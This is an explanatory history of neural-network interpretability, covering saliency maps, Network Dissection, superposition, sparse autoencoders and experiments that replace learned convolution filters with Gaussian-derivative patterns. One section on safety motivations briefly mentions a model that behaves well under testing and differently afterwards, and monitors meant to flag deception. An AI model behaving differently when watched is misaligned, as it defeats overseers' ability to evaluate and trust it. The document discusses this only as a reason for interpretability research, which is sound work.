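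An engineer could understand more of this model than its size suggests, because every Gaussian belonged to a state with a phonetic label. If the recogniser output "bin" when someone had said "pin", the engineer could compare the two words' scores slice by slice and find where /b/ had scored higher than /p/. But the comparison could show only that, for example, a slice lay closer to Gaussian 9 of one state than to any Gaussian of the other. Training had set the position of Gaussian 9, and nothing in the model recorded whether it stood for a group of speakers, a type of microphone or some accident of the recordings. Its position was even harder to interpret because cepstral coefficients have little physical meaning, which Nadeu and colleagues had criticised.

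Hinton's group trained a neural network for speech on graphics chips in 2009. The deep networks that speech engineers adopted over the next few years usually replaced only the Gaussians. They took in mel-based features and returned a score for each of the same labelled states, while the pronunciation dictionary and the search for the most likely words stayed in place. An engineer could still find the slice at which /b/ overtook /p/. Only the calculation of the score had become a black box, and there millions of weights replaced millions of means and variances that nobody had read.

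## How did the demand for understanding become interpretability research?

Soon after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, several vision researchers who had worked with hand-designed features began to study what networks had learned. In at least one laboratory, the engineers' demand for understandable representations more or less turned into a research programme. But neural network researchers had started to look inside their own systems earlier, for other reasons. Many people who joined the field later came because they were worried about what AI systems might do, and most of them had never designed a feature.

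### Feature engineers who began to study networks

The best-documented case is Antonio Torralba's laboratory at MIT. Torralba and Aude Oliva had designed GIST, a feature that summarises the layout of a whole scene, and Torralba also helped turn HOG descriptions back into pictures in 2013. A year later, he and Oliva worked with Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) on *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which studied a network trained to distinguish 205 kinds of scene. The paper's introduction describes the structure of hand-crafted features as "often clear and interpretable" and says that it remained unclear what deep networks had learned and why they worked so well. Researchers who had built features themselves were now using the opacity objection as a reason to do experiments.

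In one experiment they took a photograph that the network classified correctly and deleted one object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the network's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, and a bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstores. The training labels named only scenes, so the network had learned to pick out beds and bookcases without labels for them.

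Andrew Zisserman and Andrea Vedaldi's group at Oxford also switched to neural networks, but gave a different reason for wanting to understand them. In ImageNet's 2012 contest for locating objects, the group used part-based models and Fisher vectors, which summarise a picture's many local descriptors in one long list. In 2013 it used a network, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wrote in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that understanding such models had become "particularly relevant" now that they were the usual choice for large-scale recognition. They did not say that the older features had been easier to understand. In the inversion study described earlier, Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that hand-crafted features were not well understood either, though learned ones were understood even less. Two groups with a background in feature engineering therefore disagreed about whether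 the old features had ever been well understood.

Rob Fergus is harder to classify because he had acknowledged the success of SIFT and HOG, but by then he was already working on learned features. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called the lack of insight into networks scientifically "deeply unsatisfactory" and said that without such insight, developing better models came down to trial and error. Critics of neural networks made the same complaint, but Fergus was an advocate of learned features.

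The connection is only plausible for speech. James Glass worked at MIT on recognisers that drew on phonetic knowledge, and Karen Livescu built pronunciation models from the movements of the lips and tongue. Both later analysed trained networks. The bibliography of *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, lists Glass as co-author of several such analyses from 2017 on, most of them of translation systems. These analyses often used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activity. Such careers are consistent with the old demand having survived, but almost everyone in speech was working with networks by 2017, so the change of subject is weak evidence of motive.

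### Activation maximisation and saliency maps

The Oxford group took its first tool from neural network research. Three years before AlexNet, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what units beyond the first layer responded to. Researchers could already print first-layer filters, which often looked like strokes or edges, but a unit in the third layer has no direct connection to the pixels. Erhan and colleagues hoped to learn "how and why deep architectures work". They compared networks with one another and did not mention critics who preferred designed features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this kind of interest back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on what individual units encode and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of a network that processed sentences.

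Activation maximisation, the method of Erhan and colleagues, searches for the picture that excites a unit most. If h(x) is the unit's response to a picture x, the method looks for

x* = the x that makes h(x) largest, among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Without the limit ρ on the length of the vector of pixel values, one could raise the response indefinitely by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer unit, the input that maximizes the response is the unit's filter, scaled to length ρ. Suppose a unit multiplies two pixels by 3 and 4 and adds the results, and ρ is 10. The pixel values 6 and 8 then give a response of 50, whereas 10 and 0 give 30.

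For deeper units the program has to search. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion program, it starts with random pixels and changes them in small steps, but here each step raises the unit's response. After each step, the program rescales the picture to the allowed length. It stops when the response no longer grows. Erhan and colleagues started from nine random pictures for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern.

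Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the network's outputs. For a category such as "goose" they searched for the picture I with the highest value of

S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S(I) is the network's score for the category and λ determines how strongly the program penalises extreme pixel values. They used the score because the program could also raise the final probability by making all the other categories less likely.

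They also introduced saliency maps, which concern one particular photograph and show which pixels affect a category's score most. For a greyscale photograph I₀ the map is

M(i, j) = | ∂S/∂I(i, j) |, calculated at I₀,

and for a colour photograph it takes the largest value among the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. Suppose the score were the product of two pixels with values 5 and 1. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 would raise the score from 5 to 5.1, but raising the second by 0.1 would raise it to 5.5. The map would therefore give the second pixel a value of 5 and the first a value of 1, although the first pixel is brighter. A saliency map measures sensitivity to small changes, and a reader who takes it for a list of the network's reasons may misread it.

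The Oxford group used these maps to locate objects. Its program took the most salient pixels as the likely object, extended that region to neighbouring pixels of similar colour and drew a box around it. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for the group's own 2012 system on the same data and 29.9% for the 2013 winner. The maps were useful for locating objects even though the network had been trained only on category labels. The 2012 system had learned from pictures in which the objects were marked.

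### Tracing, covering and removing

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which part of a photograph had caused a particular response. They kept that response, set all the others in its layer to zero, and worked back towards the pixels. Some layers had kept only the strongest value in each region, and their program had recorded where each of those values came from so that it could return values to the same positions. It then set negative values to zero and applied the layer's filters, flipped horizontally and vertically. It repeated these steps for each layer below, then displayed the parts of the photograph that had contributed to the response.

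With this method Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and the second layer contained artefacts because the first layer moved its filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two, and the new network classified pictures more accurately. Much as Belongie could explain why a tiger detector reported a pumpkin, Zeiler and Fergus could look inside a network, find the cause of a problem and change the design.

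They checked their pictures by sliding a grey square across the photograph and recording how the network's output changed. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball". Zhou and colleagues used smaller squares, 11 pixels wide, to measure how much of a picture affected a given unit, making about 5,000 partly covered copies of each photograph. A unit in the last convolutional stage of their scene network could respond to a region 195 pixels across, but the region that actually affected it was only about 72 pixels across.

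Ablation does the same thing inside the network. A researcher sets the output of a unit or a whole layer to zero or to its average value, runs the examples again and measures how much the result gets worse. This tests whether the part contributes to the result, whereas a picture of what activates a unit shows only what its response correlates with. Saphra and Wiegreffe reserve the strictest sense of "mechanistic" for research that makes such causal claims.

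When removing a unit has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose two units both respond to beds with a value of 5, and the next layer takes the larger of the two values. Removing either unit leaves the output at 5, so each looks useless, but removing both lowers it to 0. Researchers therefore sometimes have to remove units in groups, and a layer of 256 units has 32,640 possible pairs.

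### Network Dissection

Zhou and colleagues had online workers name their units. The workers looked at the 60 picture regions that activated a unit most strongly, and said what the regions had in common and which ones did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the regions fitted the worker's label. This was slow and expensive. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a program and a collection of pictures in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts ranged from colours and textures to lamps, legs and kitchens.

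The program first runs all the pictures through the network and finds, for each unit k, the threshold that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Next it enlarges the unit's map of responses to the size of the picture and marks every pixel above the threshold. Finally it compares the marked pixels with those that people labelled as concept c:

IoU(k, c) = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one set),

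with both counts added up over all the pictures. IoU stands for intersection over union. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and if several concepts qualified, they kept the best.

For example, a unit might mark 1,000 pixels in a set of pictures where lamps cover 2,000 pixels, with an overlap of 150. The score is the overlap divided by the 2,850 pixels covered in total, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 85% of the pixels it marks lie outside any lamp. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to establishing what one unit does. The method also cannot find a concept that is missing from its list. Human raters accepted 71% of its labels for the last convolutional layer of a scene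 network but only 37% for the first, where the list had too few simple patterns. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people for the same two layers.

The same method let Bau and colleagues test whether single units mean anything. If one unit responds to lamps with strength a and another to wheels with strength b, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Each new unit mixes lamps and wheels, but no information is lost, because the next layer can undo the rotation. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to a layer of 256 units and found 80% fewer distinct concepts. The rotated network was exactly as accurate as the original, so an accurate network need not have readable units. But training had produced far more readable units than chance would. Hardesty (2017) reports in *Peering into neural networks* that Bau saw a hint of the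 "grandmother neuron", a disputed idea in neuroscience that one cell may respond to one particular person or thing.

Government funding followed this kind of work. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, acknowledges a contract from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which sought systems whose decisions users could understand and trust. The original Network Dissection paper does not list the contract, and the laboratory's work on scene networks goes back to 2014, so DARPA supported research that was already under way. Regulation may also have encouraged the field. Since 2018, European data protection law has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. But the law addresses cases like a refused loan, and its influence on people who study filters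 and units is only plausible.

### Circuits, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Chris Olah's circuits programme began at OpenAI in 2020, with no documented influence from feature engineers. It grew out of his earlier work on feature visualisation, which extended activation maximisation. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. He wanted to work out from the weights how units in one layer combine to form, for example, a curve detector in the next. Members of his group who moved to Anthropic compared this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Meanwhile, researchers who studied language networks had built a separate field, with its own workshop from 2018, and some complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

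Circuits are easiest to read when each unit stands for one thing, but many units don't. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves, describes superposition as the leading explanation. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has units if each feature has a direction nearly perpendicular to the others.

A small case needs only two units, which may take negative values, and three features:

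wheel = (1, 0), dog's ear = (−0.5, 0.87), printed text = (−0.5, −0.87).

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by the feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative results to zero. If the picture contains only a wheel, the units have the values 1 and 0. The results are 1 for the wheel and −0.5 each for the ear and the text, which become 0, so all three measurements are correct. If the picture contains a wheel and an ear, the units have the values 0.5 and 0.87. The wheel and the ear each measure 0.5, half their actual strength, and the text measures 0. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every measurement is 0.

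Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 3% of pictures contain at least one of them, and only about one in a hundred of those contains two or more. The network can then represent a third feature with almost no errors. If each appears in half of all pictures, half of all pictures contain at least two features, and errors are frequent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

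The result is confusing for anyone inspecting single units. The second unit in the example rises for ears, falls for text and ignores wheels, so no single word describes it. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied the effect in very small networks and pointed out that the vision network InceptionV1 has more of these mixed units in its later layers. This fits the theory, because later layers detect things like floppy ears, which are rarer in photographs than the edges detected in earlier layers. They expected superposition to occur in large networks but were much less certain that the neat geometric arrangements would. Bau's rotation test does not contradict their findings, since a layer can have many readable units and many mixed ones.

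A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. Researchers record a layer's activity x on a very large number of inputs and train a second network with two steps:

a = max(0, W·x + b), and x̂ = D·a.

The list a has many more entries than the layer has units, and each column of D is the direction of one possible feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ a(i)

as small as possible. The first term requires the list to reproduce the layer's activity, and the second favours lists with few and small entries. In the example, the activity (0.5, 0.87) corresponds to one wheel and one ear, or (1, 1, 0). The list (2, 2, 1) reproduces it equally well, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out, but its entries add up to 5 instead of 2, so the penalty favours (1, 1, 0). A trained autoencoder only approximates the best list, since it calculates a in a single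 step.

Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, they could do this for networks with billions of weights. The survey also lists known faults: some entries never activate, some duplicate others, and training from different random weights can produce different entries. It traces the method to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to photographs in 1996. The program that used paired dictionaries to turn HOG back into pictures belongs to the same mathematical tradition, but this does not make it an ancestor of the sparse autoencoder.

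### From debugging to detecting unsafe behaviour

The early studies had modest purposes. Erhan and colleagues wanted to compare networks, Zeiler and Fergus wanted to improve one, and Zhou and colleagues wanted to know why scene recognition worked. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field, the circuits community then attracted people from outside machine learning who believed that language models might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them more deeply could reduce the danger. Charities with similar concerns gave millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023, this community published mostly on blogs and forums.

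Large AI companies have adopted the same purpose. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simpler probes had done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team shifted its effort to other methods. Ten years earlier, a tool that revealed something interesting about a network would have been a success even if it caught nothing harmful.

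Barez and colleagues, who include a researcher affiliated with Anthropic, say the field aims to evaluate, predict and control models' behaviour. They argue that behavioural tests alone can miss a model that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards, so researchers need evidence from inside the model. But they consider whether understanding models makes them safer an open question. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this survey and the 2009 study of activation maximisation, so the best-documented link between the earliest of these tools and the present is a neural network researcher.

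Work on AI safety has mainly taken up the practical side of the engineers' demand rather than the scientific side. A monitor that reliably flags deception would be valuable even if nobody learned from it how a network recognises a face. The survey treats such work as "pragmatic" interpretability and distinguishes it from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of how a network works. Feature engineers seldom had a complete account of their own systems, but they could give one for SIFT's gradient histograms. Only the ambitious programme tries to give a complete account of features that nobody designed.

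## Do vision networks learn the filters that engineers designed?

Vision networks learn some features whose formulas engineers had written decades earlier. Researchers first noticed this by looking at printed filters, and later by fitting Gabor functions to the weights. More recently, they have replaced the filters in trained networks with a few standard patterns and measured how much accuracy the networks lost. These experiments are the strongest evidence, because a filter can look like a Gabor function and still differ from it in ways that affect the next layer.

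### Gabor-like filters in the first layer

First-layer filters are the easiest to inspect because their weights apply directly to pixels. AlexNet has 96 of them, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in red, green and blue. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published pictures of these filters in 2012. Many show light and dark stripes at one angle that fade towards the border, like those of a Gabor filter, and others are smooth blobs of colour. The network ran on two graphics cards, and in every training run one card ended up with mostly colourless filters and the other with mostly coloured ones. Both the filters and this split emerged during training, without anyone programming them. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) treat Gabor-like filters and colour blobs as a well-documented property of first layers in general.

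However, the learned filters only partly resembled the ones engineers designed. Zeiler and Fergus found a gap at medium detail that an engineer designing a bank of Gabor filters would be very unlikely to leave.

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, measured how closely learned filters match Gabor functions. They trained a network with 11 convolutional layers on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then fitted a Gabor function to each of the 64 filters in the first layer, which had 7 by 7 weights each, by adjusting the function's position, angle, two widths, stripe frequency, phase and amplitude. The mean correlation between filter and fit was 92.61%. Squaring this shows that a typical fitted function accounts for roughly 86% of the variation among a filter's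 weights.

But that mean covers only the 48 best-fitting filters. Bertoni and colleagues left out the other 16 and acknowledge that some filters have more complex shapes that are neither Gabor-like nor Gaussian-like. The fit is also flexible, with eight adjustable numbers for 49 weights, and they do not report how well it fits untrained filters. They also do not compare Gabor functions with Gaussian derivatives, which can look almost the same.

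Their network also had an unusual extra layer before the first one, a single 11 by 11 filter meant to imitate the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. After training, this filter had a correlation of 93.67% with Marr's edge filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. When they trained the same network without the extra layer, round Gaussian-like filters appeared among the oriented ones. The resemblance between a first layer and a bank of Gabor filters therefore depends partly on what the designer puts before that layer.

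### Eight patterns in place of thousands of filters

Deeper layers are harder to interpret. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each output map has a separate filter for every input map. A layer with 96 input maps and 96 output maps therefore has 9,216 filters, or 451,584 weights if each filter is 7 by 7. These weights determine both which spatial patterns the layer responds to and how it mixes the maps, and an observer cannot easily separate the two.

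A depthwise-separable layer does the two jobs one after the other. The depthwise step slides a single filter K(j) over each input map X(j), and the pointwise step adds up the results at each position with weights W(i, j):

Y(i) = Σ W(i, j) · ( K(j) ∗ X(j) ), summed over the input maps j,

where ∗ stands for convolution. With 96 maps this takes 96 × 49 weights for the filters and 96 × 96 for the mixing, or 13,920 in all. Engineers adopted the design because it saves computation, but it also lets researchers look at spatial filters in every layer.

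ConvNeXt V2 is a modern network of this kind. Its Tiny version has 6,624 depthwise filters, and its largest version, Huge, has 49,632. In an earlier study, Babaiee's group sorted trained depthwise filters into clusters without using labels. More than 95% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 and more than 90% of those in the original ConvNeXt fell into clusters that resembled Gaussians, differences of Gaussians or their derivatives. But a cluster could contain Gaussians of any width with any amount of noise, so the filters within it could still vary widely.

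Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then asked how few patterns would be enough. They collected the 7 by 7 filters of several trained networks, subtracted each filter's mean and scaled the result to length 1. They trained an autoencoder on these filters, which is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reproduces it. The middle layer was a single number between 0 and 1. They ran fifty evenly spaced values of that number through the second half of the autoencoder to produce fifty candidate patterns.

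Babaiee and colleagues used a greedy search to narrow down the fifty candidates. In each round, the program left out each remaining candidate in turn, measured the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, and dropped the candidate whose removal hurt accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates were left and fell steeply below eight. The researchers then took the best ten, added four similar patterns for each, and repeated the search, which ended with the eight "master key filters". The same procedure on the smaller Pico version led to a similar set.

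To measure accuracy with a reduced set, the program replaces each trained filter f by a·f′ + b, where f′ is one of the patterns, a stretches it (or flips it, if negative) and b adds the same constant to every weight. The program tries every pattern and keeps the one that comes closest to f in squared distance. If the weights of f′ add up to zero, the best values are

a = Σ f′(k)·f(k) / Σ f′(k)², and b = the mean of f,

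with both sums running over all the weights k.

A filter of 3 by 3 weights is small enough to replace by hand. Suppose training produced

3, 2, −1

7, 1, −5

2, 2, −2

and one of the patterns, a crude horizontal derivative, is

1, 0, −1

3, 0, −3

1, 0, −1.

The nine trained weights add up to 9, so b = 1. Multiplying the two arrays entry by entry and adding gives 3 + 1 + 21 + 15 + 2 + 2 = 44, and the squares of the pattern's entries add up to 22, so a = 2. The replacement is

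3, 1, −1

7, 1, −5

3, 1, −1.

The fitted derivative differs from the trained filter by 1 in four places, so the squared distance is 4. A pattern with 8 in the centre and −1 everywhere else would fit much worse. Its best a is 0, which leaves a flat filter of nine 1s at a squared distance of 92, so the program chooses the derivative. The replacement discards a slight unevenness between the top and bottom rows, and the experiment tests whether the network depended on such details.

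Babaiee and colleagues replaced every depthwise filter in several networks this way, then tested the networks on ImageNet without retraining them. Accuracy here means how often a network's first guess is right. This is stricter than the 2012 contest, which allowed five guesses.

| Network | Trained filters | Original | 50 sampled patterns | 10 sampled patterns | 8 selected patterns | 8 random patterns |
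|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% | 0.11% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

In the Huge network, replacing 49,632 filters with eight patterns lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. With eight random patterns, the network did no better than guessing among 1,000 categories, but this is a weak comparison because random patterns destroy nearly everything the filters did. The column for ten sampled patterns provides a tougher test. Those patterns came from the same autoencoder and were just as typical of trained filters, yet the Huge network reached only 2.0% accuracy with them, so not every small set of plausible shapes works. HorNet is also a useful test because it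 is built quite differently from ConvNeXt and the search for the eight patterns never measured its accuracy.

The network still uses more information than the eight patterns contain. Each of the 49,632 positions in the Huge network has its own a and b and its own choice of pattern. The a and b values add up to 99,264 fitted numbers, compared with 2.4 million weights in the original filters.

The eight patterns would have been familiar to an engineer in 1990. Four have one large positive weight next to a negative one, so they compare a position with its neighbour above, below, left or right. Two are broader and look like first derivatives of a Gaussian, one horizontal and one vertical. The seventh has a weight of 0.98 in the centre surrounded by small negative weights, like a difference of Gaussians. The eighth has 0.92 in the centre and about 0.15 at each of the four adjacent positions, which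 is a slight blur. The seventh and eighth barely change the feature map they are applied to.

### Fitting the eight patterns with scale-space theory

Tony Lindeberg, one of the founders of scale-space theory, joined two members of Babaiee's group to check this resemblance against formulas. Lindeberg and colleagues could not simply use the ordinary Gaussian, because these patterns are hardly wider than a pixel, and at that size a bell curve sampled at whole pixels no longer has the properties that the theory proves for the continuous one. They used a discrete counterpart, which describes how heat spreads if it can flow only between neighbouring points of a grid:

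T(n) = exp(−σ²) · Iₙ(σ²),

where n is the distance from the centre in pixels and Iₙ is a standard function called the modified Bessel function. With σ = 0.6, this gives 0.72 at the centre, 0.13 one pixel away and 0.01 two pixels away. The two-dimensional version multiplies a horizontal and a vertical copy.

The blur pattern fits well. Lindeberg and colleagues estimate its σ at about 0.6 in both directions, and the formula then makes each adjacent weight 0.18 times the central one. In the learned pattern, once the slightly negative background has been removed, the ratio is 0.20. (Sampling the ordinary bell curve would give 0.25.)

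The other models follow from T. For the two broad derivative patterns, the model blurs with T, subtracts the left neighbour from the right, or the lower from the upper, and halves the result. For the four narrow patterns, it subtracts adjacent positions instead. For the seventh, it keeps the central value and subtracts 0.52 times the Laplacian of T, an operation engineers use to sharpen pictures.

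For the broad derivatives, the theory predicts a ratio that nobody had built into the patterns. If one ignores the signs of a Gaussian derivative's weights, their spatial variance along the direction of the derivative is exactly twice their variance across it. The ratios in the two learned patterns are 2.08 and 2.05.

The narrow patterns fit less well. A difference between adjacent pixels should be centred half a pixel from the middle, but the learned ones are centred between 0.56 and 0.69 pixels away. One pattern that should respond only to horizontal changes in brightness also responds to vertical changes, with 29% of the strength. The learned patterns also have small irregular weights near their borders, where the formulas give almost zero. Lindeberg and colleagues call the agreement with the ideal models "far from perfect".

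Removing these irregularities lowered accuracy. A trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny scored 65.70% when the eight formulas replaced its 6,624 filters without retraining. That was the best of six ways of choosing the widths, and the worst gave 60.97%. The same type of network had kept 76.7% with the eight learned patterns, so turning the patterns into textbook formulas lowered accuracy by 11 points, more than reducing thousands of filters to eight had. The irregular weights may do something useful. Or they may do nothing in particular, and the later layers fail without them only because they were trained with them.

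When grouped by the formula each matches most closely, the 6,624 filters look rather different from AlexNet's first layer. The plain blur was the closest match for 4,176 of them, or 63%, and the sharpening pattern for another 915. Only 1,533 came closest to one of the six derivatives, which a user of SIFT or HOG would recognise as edge detectors. Among the broad derivatives, the vertical one was the closest match for 705 filters and the horizontal one for 154.

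### Networks trained with fixed filters

If the later layers fail only because they had adapted to irregular weights, a network trained with the textbook filters in place should do well. Lindeberg and colleagues tested this by installing the eight textbook filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, freezing them and training everything else for 300 passes through ImageNet. Averaged over three runs, the network reached 82.55% accuracy, compared with 82.79% when the filters could be trained as usual, a difference of about 125 of the 50,000 test pictures. Accuracy was 82.70% when the eight learned patterns were frozen instead, and 82.61% when training could adjust the widths of the textbook filters.

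This result shows that a network can work nearly as well with filters from scale-space theory, whereas the 65.70% from the replacement test measures how closely trained filters match the theory. Neither of the two papers on the eight patterns reports results for a network trained with eight frozen random patterns. Training might partly compensate for those too, so it is hard to tell how much of the 82.55% depends on having the right shapes.

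The network also benefited from earlier training. Lindeberg and colleagues chose the formula for each position by finding which of the eight came closest to the filter at that position in a fully trained network. The remaining weights started from a network with ordinary trainable filters that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. An engineer in 2005 with only the eight formulas would not have known where to put them or what starting values to use for the remaining weights.

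Experiments by Babaiee and colleagues in 2024 suggest that it may not matter very much which layer a filter is in. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects, trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made ones, and used its frozen depthwise filters in a new network for the natural ones. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with filters trained for the task. It was 86.2% when they shuffled the filters at random across the layers, and 86.9% when they used only the filters of the first three layers and repeated them throughout the network. Depthwise filters, at least, do not seem to become specialised for their task in deeper layers, contrary to what researchers had concluded from earlier experiments with an AlexNet-era design.

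Freezing the pointwise weights lowered accuracy far more than freezing the depthwise filters. A small ConvNeXt trained normally on a collection of food photographs reached 87.6%. When Babaiee and colleagues retrained it with its own depthwise filters frozen, it reached 87.3%, but with its own pointwise weights frozen it reached only 63.6%. They warn that this doesn't prove that the pointwise weights are specialised, since the network had already learned them on the same photographs. Freezing one half of a network may simply make the other half harder to train.

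Fixed filters helped most where labelled pictures were scarce. Babaiee and colleagues report that the small ConvNeXt, trained on 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs, named the breed correctly 36.3% of the time with ordinary training and 66.4% with the eight patterns frozen. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, the frozen patterns did slightly worse, at 96.3% compared with 96.9%. Fixed features had the same advantage in LeCun's test on Caltech-101, but those features came from a designer's knowledge, whereas the eight patterns came from networks trained on over a million photographs.

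### Pointwise weights, ordinary convolutions and vision transformers

The eight patterns describe only a small part of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Its depthwise filters contain about 325,000 weights and its pointwise layers about 26 million. Before any of these filters run, an initial layer cuts the photograph into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and turns each into 96 numbers. The experiments didn't change that layer. HOG subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right, but a filter in ConvNeXt's twelfth layer that does the same subtraction compares two values of a learned feature that may have no name, so an engineer would recognise the operation without knowing what it had been applied to.

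All the replacement results come from depthwise-separable networks, and Lindeberg and colleagues tested only ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. In ordinary convolutional networks, the evidence for familiar filters is still mostly about the first layer. The closest thing to a test of deeper layers is an experiment by Babaiee and colleagues on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in which they reused filters learned on man-made objects to classify natural ones. The network kept 92.5% of its original accuracy with all 49 convolutional layers transferred and frozen, but smaller ResNets kept much less. This experiment measures whether filters are useful for another task, and useful filters need not resemble those that engineers designed.

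Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, offer even less to compare. A typical one divides the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of weighted sums for each. This is a convolution whose filters move 16 pixels at a time, so its weights can be displayed as images, like AlexNet's. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2021), showed the principal components of these weights, the patterns that account for most of the differences among the filters. They thought the components looked like plausible building blocks for the fine detail within a square.

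That is a visual impression, like the one people had of AlexNet's filters in 2012, but it is weaker because each principal component blends all the filters and can be smooth and regular even if no single filter is. After this first layer, a vision transformer mostly combines information from different squares by attention, with weights it recalculates for each picture. Its later layers therefore have no fixed spatial filters to replace with Gaussians.

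## Why do engineers and networks arrive at the same filters?

Even when training starts from random weights, networks often learn filters close to the ones engineers designed. The four main explanations for this lead to different predictions.

One possible explanation is the content of photographs. If natural images are full of edges, any method that adapts to them should end up with edge filters, whatever its task. It should also learn different filters from pictures with different content. Scale-space theory instead derives the filters from symmetries, such as treating all positions, directions and sizes alike. If this explanation is right, learned filters should have the exact proportions of Gaussian derivatives, and the choice of photographs should matter little.

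A third explanation is convolution. A network that slides small filters over a picture and pools the responses may favour stripes and edges by construction, in which case untrained filters should work nearly as well as trained ones. A fourth is that designers copied biology. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at one angle, and LeCun, in *Learning Hierarchies of Visual Features*, calls his design a "Hubel-Wiesel architecture". Imitation explains why engineers liked oriented filters, but if it were the full explanation, a learning method with no parts borrowed from biology should find different filters.

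### Sparse coding

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain the cells in the visual cortex from the statistics of photographs. They described each small patch of a photograph, I(x, y), as a sum of basis patterns φ(i), each in an amount a(i). All patches share the same patterns, but the amounts differ from patch to patch. Their program looks for patterns and amounts that minimise

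E = Σ [ I(x, y) − Σ a(i)·φ(i)(x, y) ]² + λ · Σ S( a(i)/σ ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels and the others over the patterns. As in a sparse autoencoder, the two terms are the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, with λ for the weight of the penalty, σ for a scaling constant and S for a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²). With the logarithm and σ = 1, two amounts of 1 cost 2 · log 2 = 1.39, while a single amount of 1.41, which has the same total energy, costs only log 3 = 1.10. The penalty therefore favours describing a patch with few patterns.

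Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program keeps the patterns fixed and finds the best amounts. It then changes every pattern by

Δφ(i) = η · a(i) · (I − Î), averaged over many patches,

where Î is the reconstructed patch and η the size of the step. If a pattern was active where the reconstruction came out too dark, the pattern becomes brighter at those pixels.

A row of eight pixels that crosses an edge shows why this leads to edge-shaped patterns. Let the first four values be −1 and the last four be 1, let every pattern have length 1, and let S be |x|. Single-pixel patterns need eight amounts of size 1, for a total penalty of 8. Two sine waves with the right phases need amounts of 2.61 and 1.08, for a total of about 3.7. One step-shaped pattern needs a single amount of 2.83. All three descriptions reproduce the row exactly, so minimizing the penalty selects the step.

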